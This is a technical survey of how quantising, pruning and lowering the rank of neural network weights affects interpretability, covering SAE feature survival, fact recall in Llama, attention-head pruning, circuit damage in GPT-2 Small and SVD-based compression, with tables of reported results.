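### Features in rounded language models

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* tests whether rounded copies of a network keep the features that researchers find in the original. It uses one SAE, trained on the original, to read both networks on the same text, then correlates each feature's activations in the two networks. A feature survives if the correlation is above 0.9 and counts as damaged if it is below 0.5. The test includes only features active on more than 0.1 per cent of tokens.

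The study used plain rounding, with a separate step size for each neuron. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, and the much smaller Pythia-70M.

| Bits per weight | Gemma: change in perplexity | Gemma: features surviving | Pythia: change in perplexity | Pythia: features surviving |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | +1.0% | 98.3% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | +2.3% | 86.3% |
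| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | +14.7% | 62.4% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | +71.2% | 38.0% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | +371.1% | 14.5% |

Gemma at 7 bits is the most striking case, because its perplexity improved while nearly a fifth of its features fell below the threshold. This improvement is hard to trust, because Gemma's perplexity before rounding was 459, or 46 when the model was given more of the preceding text. Frantar and colleagues measured a perplexity of 28 for an OPT model with only 125 million weights, on text from the same collection. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the comparison is rough, but a gap this large suggests a problem with how the study ran or scored Gemma. Pythia's perplexity, by contrast, got worse as features were lost.

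The decline in features is better supported, since it appears in both models and at a second layer of Pythia. How large it looks depends on the threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80 per cent of features survived at a threshold of 0.8, but only 44 per cent at 0.95. In Gemma, no active feature was damaged in the stricter sense at 6 bits, so rounding had mostly blurred the features, but 55 per cent were damaged at 4 bits. A method like GPTQ would probably do less harm at the same number of bits.

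Weak features were damaged most. In the study, 92 per cent of the quarter of Gemma's features with the highest peak activations survived at 6 bits, compared with 5 per cent of the quarter with the lowest. Removing small weights until perplexity rose by a similar amount damaged largely the same features. An auditor who relied on a faint signal in the original model could therefore easily lose it in a compressed copy. These results concern one fixed SAE, and whether an SAE from the original model works on a copy is a separate question.

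### Facts and neurons

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, studied what goes wrong when a quantised model fails to recall a fact. They quantised Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ and tested it with prompts such as "The capital of France is". Of 7,777 facts that the original model got right, the 4-bit copy missed 2,116, or 27 per cent. When it missed a fact, it usually still ranked the right answer near the top.

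To find where the errors came from, Zhou and colleagues replaced the 4-bit copy's activations with the original's, one at a time. Doing this in the early layers at the last token of the subject ("France" in the example) made the copy much more likely to give the right answer, so its later layers could evidently still use the information. Switching off activations also showed that the copy depended on the same positions and layers as the original. They conclude that 4-bit rounding adds noise to a computation that remains largely intact.

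At 2 bits, the model's accuracy fell to zero, and supplying the original's activations at the subject no longer helped. More than 30 per cent of the signals that switch neurons on or off had the wrong sign, and the most active 1 per cent of neurons overlapped with the original's by only about 18 per cent. When Zhou and colleagues rounded only the first two of the model's 32 layers to 2 bits, it lost more than half of the facts that the 4-bit copy had kept. A copy this damaged is useless as a surrogate for the original, but the number of bits alone does not determine when this happens, since Frantar and colleagues got reasonable perplexity from 2-bit copies of much larger models.

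Zhou and colleagues also repaired the 4-bit copy without retraining it. Keeping the first two layers at 8 bits restored 68 per cent of the forgotten facts, and amplifying the output of the model's most confident layer raised this to 75 per cent. These figures probably overstate the benefit of the repair, because the test included only facts that the copy had forgotten. Almost any change to the rounding would restore some of those facts, and it might lose others that the copy had kept.

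In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) compared 16-bit models with 8-bit and 4-bit copies to look for broader changes in how models use their neurons. They examined MLP neurons in the first, middle and last layers. Accuracy usually fell by only 1 to 4 per cent, although the 8-bit copy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, became 17 per cent less accurate at judging whether film reviews were positive.

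Rounding hardly affected the share of "dead" neurons, whose activations stay close to zero on every input. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, it was 23.35 per cent at 16 bits and 23.43 per cent at 4 bits. Singh and Sajjad also counted the neurons that contributed most to the answers to yes-or-no questions. They estimated each neuron's contribution with integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to the neuron as the input changes from a blank to the real text. They counted a neuron if, for at least one question, its contribution was more than 80 per cent of the largest in its layer.

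| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

Rounding the weights increased the number of important neurons in some models and decreased it in others, so it did not consistently leave fewer neurons to study. The number of neuron pairs with nearly the same activations fell in Phi-2 and rose slightly in Llama 2.

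Singh and Sajjad found no drastic change that would discourage engineers from using quantisation. Their counts of important neurons are less reassuring for interpretation, because they don't show whether the same neurons are important before and after rounding. Llama 2 has almost the same number at 8 bits as at 16, but in principle they could all be different neurons.

### Explanations of image classifiers

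*Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compared which parts of an image matter to a network before and after rounding its weights. The researchers trained five image classifiers to tell pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles, then rounded the weights to 8 and 4 bits with a method that, like GPTQ, tries to preserve each layer's output. Accuracy fell only slightly.

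Among other tools, Rabbi and colleagues used LIME, which makes many altered versions of an image, records the network's predictions for them, and fits a simple model that scores each region by its influence. They took the highest-scoring 20 per cent of each image for the original network and for the copy. They then measured the overlap with the same ratio as in network dissection, dividing the area in both selections by the area in at least one.

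For VGG-19, an older and fairly simple network, the average overlap was 0.692 at 8 bits and 0.440 at 4 bits. This means the original and the copy shared about 82 per cent of their top regions at 8 bits and 61 per cent at 4 bits. Two regions chosen at random would overlap by about 0.11.

The result depended heavily on the network. DenseNet-161 still had an overlap of 0.780 at 4 bits, while EfficientNet-B0 had only 0.143 at 8 bits, barely better than chance. LIME alters images at random, so its results can vary even for the same network, which may explain some of EfficientNet-B0's low overlap. This randomness is unlikely to explain all of VGG-19's drop, since LIME gave much closer agreement at 8 bits.

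Rabbi and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that most affect a network's score for a class. When the original classified an image correctly and the copy did not, the two maps were negatively correlated on average. The researchers interpret this as a shift in the evidence the network uses. However, if each map explains the class that its own network chose, we should expect some difference, because different parts of an image suggest different classes, such as pizza and steak.

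They then covered the highest-scoring regions and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. They also uncovered those regions in a blurred image and measured how quickly it rose. The explanations mostly did about as well on these tests for the copies as for the originals. A picture of a bicycle contains several useful clues, and two networks can rely on different ones.

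## Removing weights, neurons and attention heads

Pruning removes parts of a network, whereas rounding its weights keeps them all. Unstructured pruning sets the individual weights that seem least useful to zero, wherever they are in the network. Structured pruning deletes whole neurons, attention heads or channels.

Only structured pruning, which removes whole neurons or attention heads, leaves fewer parts to explain. If scattered pruning removes half the weights of a neuron with 4,096 inputs, a person still has to explain that neuron and its remaining inputs, about 2,048 of them. Tracing a circuit then means checking fewer connections, but still far more than the few dozen per neuron in networks trained to be sparse.

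### What disappears with each part

An MLP's output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

MLP(h) = Σ f(uᵢ · h) vᵢ

Here uᵢ is neuron i's row in the first matrix, vᵢ is its column in the second, and f is the non-linear function. The equation omits some constant offsets. Deleting neuron i removes its term from the sum and its row and column from the matrices. In models such as Llama, each neuron also has a second input row that acts as a gate, which is removed too.

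The output of the attention step is a similar sum, with one term for each head. Software usually stacks the matrices of all the heads in a layer. Each head in GPT-2 Small works with 64 numbers per position, so deleting one removes 64 rows from each of the stacked query, key and value matrices, and 64 columns from the output matrix.

| Part of GPT-2 Small | What disappears with it | Weights lost | Number in the model |
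|---|---|---:|---:|
| Single weight | One entry of one matrix | 1 | 85 million |
| Neuron | One row and one column | 1,536 | 36,864 |
| Attention head | 192 rows and 64 columns | 196,608 | 144 |
| Channel of the residual stream | A row or column of every matrix in every layer | 110,592 | 768 |

The table leaves out biases and the token and position embeddings. Deleting a neuron or a head doesn't change the width of the residual stream, so the rest of the network can run as before, whereas deleting a channel of the residual stream affects every layer at once.

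### Deciding what to remove

Testing every possible deletion would take too long, so engineers give each part an importance score and remove the parts with the lowest scores. The simplest score for a weight is its magnitude, |w|. For a neuron or a head, the equivalent is the Euclidean length of its weight vector, √Σw².

Magnitude ignores how large a weight's input is. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which multiplies the two:

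score = |w| × ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of that input over a sample of text.

Suppose a neuron computes 0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂. On a sample of four tokens, x₁ is always 20 or −20, and x₂ is always 1 or −1.

| Weight | Magnitude | ‖x‖ | Wanda score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 0.1 | 40 | 4 |
| Second | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight, and Wanda would remove the second. When x₁ is 20 and x₂ is 1, the neuron outputs 2.5. Removing the second weight lowers the output to 2.0, but removing the first lowers it to 0.5.

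Such differences are common in large language models. Sun and colleagues note that in models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few channels carry values roughly 100 times larger than usual, and that the models' predictions depend on them. Even small weights on those channels can strongly affect the predictions.

Wanda also compares each weight only with the others that feed the same neuron, so that every neuron loses the same share of its inputs. The table shows the perplexity of two LLaMA models on Wikipedia articles after half of each model's weights were pruned. SparseGPT, which is closely related to GPTQ, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the ones it removes.

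| Method | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 5.68 | 3.56 |
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 5.90 |
| Wanda | 7.26 | 4.57 |
| SparseGPT | 7.22 | 4.57 |

Much of the harm from magnitude pruning came from comparing weights whose inputs differ in size. Sun and colleagues tested a version that compared each weight only with others applied to the same input. The input's size then no longer affected the ranking, so magnitude pruning and Wanda removed the same weights. LLaMA 7B's perplexity was 8.86, much closer to Wanda's usual result than to the 17.29 from ordinary magnitude pruning.

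Wanda is appealing for interpretation because it doesn't change the weights it keeps, so every connection in the copy also exists in the original at the same strength. The copy may still compute its answers differently, since a neuron may respond differently once half its inputs are gone. Retraining the remaining weights lowered perplexity to 5.98, but the copy's weights then no longer matched the original's. The method also works poorly when too many weights are removed. With 70 per cent removed, perplexity without retraining was 84.50.

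Gradient-based scores estimate how much a deletion would change the network's loss. For a single weight, *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) gives

change in loss ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w + ½w² · ∂²L/∂w²

If a weight is 0.5 and the gradient ∂L/∂w is −0.02, the first term predicts that removing the weight will raise the loss by 0.01. Engineers most often use this term alone, according to *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023). After training, the first term is close to zero on the full training data, which is why Hassibi and Stork relied on the second. On a narrower set of inputs, such as computer code, the first term can still estimate which parts matter for one task. To score a neuron or head, engineers add up w · ∂L/∂w over all its weights and take the absolute value of the sum.

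### Fewer weights, but not smaller circuits

Pruning scattered weights might still make circuits smaller, since each neuron has fewer connections. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tests this on a vision transformer that classifies images. Retraining can change a network even without pruning, so the study compares the pruned and retrained copies with a dense network retrained in the same way.

Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning that they fell more clearly into separate groups. The circuits for recognising particular classes of image contained fewer weights, but only because the whole network did. They took up at least as large a share of the remaining weights, and they shared as many parts with one another as before. This agrees with Frankle and Bau's finding that pruning an image classifier did not give it more readable units. Training a network to be sparse does seem to produce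 smaller circuits, so the number of zero weights alone doesn't explain why those circuits are smaller.

### Attention heads in translation models

In 2019, two groups of researchers studied how many of its attention heads a transformer needs. Both worked on translation models, in which an encoder processed the original sentence and a decoder generated the translation. Some heads moved information within the encoder, some within the decoder, and others from the encoder to the decoder.

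In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads one at a time from an English-to-French model and measured the effect with BLEU, a standard score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Only 8 of the 96 heads within the encoder made a statistically significant difference to the model's score of 36.05 when removed, and removing 4 of those 8 improved it. In most layers, they could remove all but one head with little effect. The main exception was the last layer of heads between the encoder and the decoder, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by 13.56 points.

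They also removed heads from many layers together, without retraining. Trying every combination was impossible, so they ranked the heads with a gradient-based score:

score = average of |head's output · gradient of the loss with respect to that output|

Taking the absolute value before averaging was crucial because it keeps opposite effects from cancelling. Suppose a head reduces the loss by 0.2 on half the inputs and increases it by 0.2 on the rest. Its signed average would be zero, so the head would seem irrelevant. With absolute values, its score is 0.2.

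Michel and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the translation model's heads without a noticeable loss in performance, and about 40 per cent of the heads in BERT, a Google language model they had adapted to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Performance fell sharply when they removed more. These shares are much lower than one might expect from the single-head tests, probably because heads can substitute for one another. If two heads do the same job, the model can lose either one but not both, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time could dismiss both.

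The heads that mattered most on one kind of text also tended to matter on another, with a correlation above 0.5. But Michel and colleagues did not investigate what the remaining heads did.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, did. Their English-to-Russian model had 48 heads within the encoder, 8 in each of 6 layers. Before pruning anything, they looked for heads with recognisable roles and found three kinds:

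- Positional heads gave their strongest attention to the word immediately before or after the current one at least 90 per cent of the time.
- Syntactic heads linked words with a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. To count, a head had to beat a simple guess based on the usual distance between such words by at least 10 per cent. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head for getting from an object to its verb was right 84 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for the guess.
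- One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. In the subtitles model, it picked one of the two rarest words in 83 per cent of the sentences that contained an uncommon word.

These roles did not cover all the heads. The others might have been unnecessary, or they might have done something important that was harder to recognise. Voita and colleagues used pruning to find out. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training the encoder to minimise

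translation loss + λ × expected number of open gates

A larger λ closes more gates. Random noise during training pushed each gate to end up almost fully open or closed. The researchers kept the decoder's weights fixed so that it could not take over work from the encoder.

On subtitles, the model lost only 0.25 BLEU points with 4 of the 48 encoder heads left. On a more difficult dataset with longer sentences, it lost 0.15 points with 10 left. Pruning removed the heads with recognisable roles last. A subtitles model with 17 heads still had all the roles the researchers had identified.

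This is the clearest early case of pruning helping with interpretation. Pruning reduced the number of encoder heads to explain from 48 to 10 or fewer, and it showed that translation did not depend much on the heads nobody could explain. But Voita and colleagues had already found the heads' roles in the unpruned model, so pruning only confirmed their explanation. The roles describe which words a head attends to, but not what information it takes from them.

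As the number of heads fell, some of the remaining positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. A researcher who studied only the smallest model would have found single heads doing two jobs that separate heads did in the original. The crowding argument predicts this sort of change, and retraining allows it. Retraining probably also helps explain why Voita and colleagues could remove so many more heads than Michel and colleagues, although the models differed too.

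Voita and colleagues also pruned heads in all parts of the model, which worked better than starting with fewer heads. On the more difficult dataset, their smallest pruned model kept 26 of the 144 heads and scored 28.90, compared with 29.6 for the full model. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored 28.41. This fits Mozer and Smolensky's argument for training with spare units.

More recent theoretical work tries to explain why heads specialise even though a network can do without many of them. In a toy model from *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), pruning can remove all but about one head per hidden feature. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that dividing a fixed number of dimensions among several heads reduces interference between the relations they track, but a head with too few dimensions cannot represent its relation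 properly.

### Which features survive

Attention heads are large units, and a head may survive while the features it reads or writes change. Borobia and colleagues, who matched SAE features before and after scattered pruning, tested both Wanda and magnitude pruning on three small language models. A feature survived if its direction and one in the pruned copy's dictionary were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

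| Model | Weights removed | Features surviving: Wanda | Features surviving: magnitude | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: Wanda | Perplexity: magnitude |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 66.9% | 52.1% | 64.2 | 822 | 333 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 79.4% | 21.3% | 410 | 489 | 2,359 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 71.1% | 51.1% | 17.7 | 53.1 | 2,583 |

Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning in all three models. Some of this advantage may come from how Borobia and colleagues grouped the weights for comparison. They compared weights across the whole network for magnitude pruning but within each neuron for Wanda, and Sun and colleagues found that this choice matters a great deal.

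The perplexities are harder to interpret. Gemma 2's was already 410 before pruning, which the researchers attribute partly to short passages of text. In Gemma 3, Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning but damaged the model's predictions more, contrary to the usual pattern and to the paper's own summary. Magnitude pruning made Llama useless as a language model, but half of its features still had a match. We can therefore infer little from a list of surviving features about whether a pruned model still works.

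Rare features survived better than common ones in nearly every condition. When magnitude pruning removed 30 per cent of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0 per cent of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6 per cent of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues hypothesise that rare features depend on weights that fewer other features use, but the SAEs' starting values may also account for part of the pattern.

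Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features were the important ones. They switched off the 100 best-matched features one at a time, then the 100 worst-matched, and measured the change in the model's output. In the original Gemma 3, the average KL divergence was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The two groups differed by at most 1.2 per cent in every model, and they concluded that survival does not predict causal importance.

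However, the test may have been unable to detect a difference. To switch off a feature, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, minus that feature. The reconstruction alone missed between 36 and 41 per cent of the variation in the original models' activations. Each SAE used only 64 features per token, so the average feature in Gemma 3 was active on fewer than 1 per cent of tokens. A divergence of 0.7 is implausibly large for removing one such feature. If the researchers compared the result with the untouched model's output, most of the divergence probably came from the reconstruction, so it would have been about the same whichever feature they removed.

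### Pruning that keeps an SAE usable

Training new SAEs is expensive, so researchers would often prefer to apply the original's SAE to the pruned copy. Gupte and colleagues worked out when this should be possible. If pruning changes a weight matrix from W to W′, they define its *perturbation energy* as

ε² = average of ‖(W − W′)x‖²

where x is the matrix's input. This is essentially the error that GPTQ tries to minimise. In the two-weight example, removing the first weight gives a perturbation energy of 4, and removing the second gives 0.25. Their bound on the SAE's error is equivalent to

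error after pruning ≤ error before pruning + (1 + L) × ε

Both errors are root-mean-square averages, and L is the largest factor by which the SAE can magnify a change in its input. A small ε therefore guarantees that the SAE reconstructs the activations almost as well as before.

Magnitude pruning minimises ε² only if all inputs are equally large on average and do not vary together. Wanda accounts for the size of the inputs but not for how they vary together, and SparseGPT accounts for both. Gupte and colleagues therefore expected magnitude pruning to do the most damage and SparseGPT the least.

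They tested this by removing half the weights of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives average results for the middle third of its layers, where SAE performance dropped most. Higher scores are better.

| Copy | Match to the model's outputs | Variation explained | Removing a false association | Affecting only the intended concept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.989 | 0.876 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 0.778 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
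| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.851 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.828 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

The first two scores measure how well the SAE's reconstruction can replace the real activations. The others measure what happens when researchers switch off ten features, for example to break a false association between gender and profession. After magnitude pruning, the match to the model's outputs fell by less than 3 per cent, but the score for removing a false association fell by 57 per cent. Even with Wanda, that score fell by 21 per cent. Interventions on features in a pruned copy therefore need to be tested directly.

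The theory correctly predicted that magnitude pruning would do worst, but it did not correctly rank the other two methods, since Wanda beat SparseGPT on all four scores in these layers. The middle layers also had the lowest perturbation energy of their own, although their SAEs degraded most. Gupte and colleagues think damage from earlier layers builds up there, which a calculation done one layer at a time would miss.

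They therefore tried removing fewer weights from the early layers. Their schedule removed 20 per cent of the weights in the first layer and rose to 60 per cent by the middle layers, for an average of about 50 per cent. With Wanda, perplexity was 148, compared with 212 when they removed the same share from every layer. With SparseGPT, it was 98, compared with 141. The researchers call this result preliminary. They compared only perplexity, so it isn't known whether the schedule also protects the SAE's features.

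### How pruning breaks a known circuit

Researchers can also judge a pruned copy by examining a circuit already mapped in the original model. Sumanathilaka and Faumi did this for GPT-2 Small with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. Some heads detect that one name appears twice, others reduce attention to that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name into the prediction.

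Sumanathilaka and Faumi made twelve pruned copies without retraining them. They removed either heads or neurons, chosen by magnitude or at random. The table shows some of the results, including each copy's perplexity on simple children's stories and how often it preferred the right name to the wrong one.

| Parts removed | Perplexity | Right name preferred |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 11.5 | 94.8% |
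| 30% of heads, by magnitude | 23.4 | 51.4% |
| 50% of heads, by magnitude | 41.2 | 45.7% |
| 30% of heads, at random | 140.1 | 36.4% |
| 30% of neurons, by magnitude | 74.6 | 17.7% |
| 70% of neurons, by magnitude | 18,934 | 42.2% |

Removing half the heads by magnitude deleted the name movers and left the copy close to guessing. Sumanathilaka and Faumi call this *zeroing*. The magnitude score was based on query weights, which tend to be small in name movers, so it selected some of the most important heads for the task for removal.

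Removing 30 per cent of the neurons inverted the model's preference. All 26 heads remained, but the copy preferred the wrong name more than four times out of five. The name movers together raised the right name's score relative to the wrong one's by 3.58 in the original, but lowered it by 1.10 in the copy, where one of them gave 65 per cent of its attention to the wrong name and only 5 per cent to the right one. The heads could still copy names, but the information that determined which name they copied had become corrupted. Checking only that the circuit's heads were still present would not have revealed this fault.

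Even so, the inverted copy had lower perplexity than the copy with 30 per cent of its heads removed at random. Removing more neurons then raised accuracy, but only because so little of the circuit's signal was left that accuracy returned to chance level.

The results depend on the circuit. Sumanathilaka and Faumi repeated the experiment with the year-completion task that Conmy and colleagues had used to test ACDC. This task relies mainly on MLPs. Removing 30 per cent of the neurons by magnitude lowered accuracy from 94.0 per cent to 0.2 per cent, while removing the same share of heads lowered it to 66.1 per cent. There may be no kind of part that is safe to prune for every behaviour.

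These experiments show what can go wrong, but not how often it would happen in a copy good enough to use as a surrogate. The inverted copy's perplexity was more than six times the original's, and a simple test on the names would have exposed the problem. The explanation of the inversion is also uncertain, because the paper attributes it to the loss of the neurons with the largest weights, but the method it describes removes those with the smallest.

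### Pruning down to one skill

A surrogate for one narrow skill could in principle be much smaller than a surrogate for the whole network. Researchers would keep the neurons that the skill needs and delete the rest. This works cleanly only if different skills use different neurons.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found that a network's skills often aren't confined to particular components. They trained small networks on a puzzle with 18 bits and six switches, each assigned three of the bits. The network had to output whether the bits assigned to the active switches contained an odd number of ones. Turning on the first three switches required one skill, and turning on the other three required another, which used different bits.

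The researchers scored each neuron by how much its removal changed the loss on the first skill, then removed the lowest-scoring neurons. Performance on that skill usually fell quickly, but 1,000 further steps of training could restore it. That was too little training to learn the skill from scratch, so some of the original mechanism must have survived. They then pruned as far as they could without permanently losing the first skill. Even then, a little training could often restore part of the second skill. The results varied a lot with the network's random starting point, and in some networks the skills separated cleanly.

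Superposition is one possible reason. Suppose a network stores two features, A and B, in two neurons whose activations are A + B and A − B. A skill that needs only A still needs both neurons, because A is half the sum of their activations. Deleting the second neuron leaves only A + B, which isn't enough to recover A. Removing the direction for B, instead of a neuron, could keep A intact.

To concentrate the skill in fewer neurons, Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the first skill with an added penalty known as the group lasso:

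penalty = λ × Σ √(sum of squares of one neuron's weights)

Because of the square root, the pressure on a neuron's weights doesn't fade as they shrink, so the penalty can push a whole neuron to zero. After this training, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the first skill, and they could no longer recover the second. The trained copy is a better surrogate in one sense, since it has fewer irrelevant parts. But the penalty works by moving the skill into different neurons, so the skill may not be arranged in the copy as it was in the original.

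Michaud and colleagues then pruned neurons from Llama 3.2 1B, keeping only its ability to predict Python code. They chose the neurons with a gradient-based score and retrained the pruned model on Python. The group lasso made the model easier to prune, but pruning it directly and then retraining was more efficient. For a given model size and amount of training text, this method also gave better predictions than training a small network from scratch or distilling one.

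After a moderate amount of retraining, copies that had lost randomly chosen neurons did about as well as copies that had lost the lowest-scoring ones. If the original had a distinct group of Python neurons, preserving them should have given the copy a lasting advantage. A researcher therefore can't assume that the neurons left in a pruned and retrained copy were the ones that handled Python in the original.

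The score may be part of the problem. It correlated only moderately with the effect of removing a neuron, and it averaged the neuron's estimated effect over inputs before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative effects could cancel. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a better pruning method might separate skills more successfully. They also did not test how much the Llama copies could still do besides Python, so it is unclear how narrow the copies were.

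It is uncertain what large models learn. If a model's general ability comes from many separate circuits for particular tasks, it should be possible to move the circuits for one task into a much smaller network. If it comes from a single algorithm that the model uses for everything, a small surrogate for one skill may have to contain most of that algorithm.

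## Lowering the rank of weight matrices

Pruning deletes neurons or heads. Lowering the rank of a weight matrix instead removes directions, so it could in principle drop one feature and keep another that uses the same neurons.

### Splitting a matrix into directions

The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes any weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has a read direction v, a write direction u and a strength σ, called its singular value. For an input x, the matrix computes

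Wx = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · x) uᵢ

Piece i takes the part of x along the read direction vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and outputs the result along the write direction uᵢ. The read directions are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the write directions.

To lower the rank to r, engineers keep the r strongest pieces and drop the others. According to the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other matrix of rank r comes closer to W, measured by the sum of squared differences between their entries.

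For example, a small layer might have two outputs, 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂. Its weight matrix can be split into two parts. The first has a singular value of 4 and depends on the sum of the inputs, and the second has a singular value of 2 and depends on their difference. Reducing the matrix to rank 1 keeps only the first part, so both outputs become 2x₁ + 2x₂. If the inputs are 1 and 0, the original layer outputs 3 and 1, while the rank-1 version outputs 2 and 2.

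### How much space a lower rank saves

An m × n matrix has mn weights. The two factors of a rank-r version have r(m + n) weights between them, so they save space only if

r < mn / (m + n)

The table applies this to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

| Rank | Weights in the two factors | Share of the original |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,096 | 33.6 million | 200% |
| 3,686 | 30.2 million | 180% |
| 2,048 | 16.8 million | 100% |
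| 1,638 | 13.4 million | 80% |
| 512 | 4.2 million | 25% |

A low-rank version of a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix is stored as two smaller matrices, which together take less space than the original only if the rank is below 2,048. Dropping a tenth of the directions therefore nearly doubles the storage, and removing a fifth of the weights requires dropping three-fifths of the directions.

Reducing a matrix's rank from 4,096 to 3,000 is useless to an engineer, but it might help someone interpreting the network, because it leaves about a quarter fewer directions to explain.

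### Preserving outputs instead of weights

The theorem guarantees a small error in the weights, but a surrogate must have a small error in its outputs. In the tiny layer, suppose a sample of text produces two inputs, (5, −5) and (1, 1). The two numbers in the first input differ by 10, so the weaker piece produces most of the layer's output over the sample.

| Piece | Singular value | Output lost by dropping it |
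|---|---:|---:|
| Sum of the inputs | 4 | 5.7 |
| Difference of the inputs | 2 | 14.1 |

Ordinary SVD would drop the wrong piece. An earlier correction, ASVD, first scales each input by its average size. That doesn't help here, because both inputs have an average size of 3, and the scaling ignores the relevant fact that they tend to have opposite signs.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-LLM*, account for how the inputs vary together. Like GPTQ, their method minimises the output error on a sample of inputs X, but the new matrix W′ has a lower rank instead of rounded weights:

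‖WX − W′X‖

The method finds a matrix S for which SSᵀ = XXᵀ, applies SVD to WS instead of W, drops the pieces with the smallest singular values, and multiplies by S⁻¹ to undo the change. The output error from dropping one piece then equals its singular value, and the error from dropping several is the square root of the sum of their squared singular values. In the example, the singular values of WS are 5.7 and 14.1, so the method drops the right piece.

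*Compressing What Matters* (Ntovas, Doumanoglou et al., 2026) cites earlier research which found that most weight matrices in transformers are not close to low rank, but that the activations passing through them are. Compression can therefore remove much of a matrix only because the matrix rarely receives inputs that would use the removed directions.

The table shows the perplexity of LLaMA 7B after three methods of lowering the rank of its weight matrices. The first three columns of scores are for Wikipedia articles, and the last is for general web text.

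| Weights removed | Plain SVD | ASVD | SVD-LLM | SVD-LLM, web text |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 5.68 | 5.68 | 5.68 | 7.34 |
| 20% | 20,061 | 11.14 | 7.94 | 15.84 |
| 40% | 52,489 | 1,407 | 13.11 | 49.83 |
| 60% | 105,474 | 57,057 | 42.30 | 246.89 |

Removing even 20 per cent of the model with plain SVD makes it unusable. Larger models withstand it better, and the perplexity of LLaMA 65B rose only to 11.27 when the same share was removed.

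SVD-LLM does far better, but its results on Wikipedia overstate how well it works because its sample inputs came from the same collection of articles. With 20 per cent of the weights removed, perplexity rose by 40 per cent on Wikipedia but more than doubled on web text, to just under ASVD's 15.93. Average accuracy on seven reasoning tests fell from 52 to 44 per cent, while the ruined plain-SVD copy still scored 31 per cent. Wanda raised perplexity on Wikipedia by less, even when it removed half of the same model's weights.

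One advantage of SVD-LLM for interpretation is that, given the same input, the cut matrix produces the original's output with some write directions missing and nothing added. This no longer holds when SVD-LLM removes 40 per cent or more of the weights, because it then recalculates the write directions to compensate for errors from earlier layers. The choice of directions also depends on the sample text, so a surrogate made from Wikipedia articles may lack directions that the original uses for computer code.

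### Choosing a rank for each matrix

Engineers also have to decide how much to cut from each matrix. Giving them all the same rank is simple but wasteful because, as *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) points out, matrices of similar size differ greatly in how much the model's loss depends on them. *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) estimates the error from cutting each matrix and uses that to decide how much to cut from it.

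Sundrani, Tudisco and Minervini (2025), in *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection*, set the ranks by training. They put a switch on every singular value and train only the switches, using 3,000 Wikipedia documents. Training rewards switching values off but penalises changes to the model's activations at the middle layer and just before the output. It also encourages neighbouring singular values to be kept or removed together. If a matrix loses very few singular values, they restore it completely, because the factors would take up more space than the original.

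An alternative to this method is a search that tries ten possible cuts for one matrix at a time while leaving the rest of the network intact. With 20 per cent of the weights of Llama 2 13B removed, the learned ranks gave scores 12 per cent higher than the search did on MMLU and 3.5 per cent higher on a set of yes-or-no questions. Matching activations inside the network is a better goal for a surrogate than matching only the network's answers, though with two checkpoints the steps in between can still change a lot.

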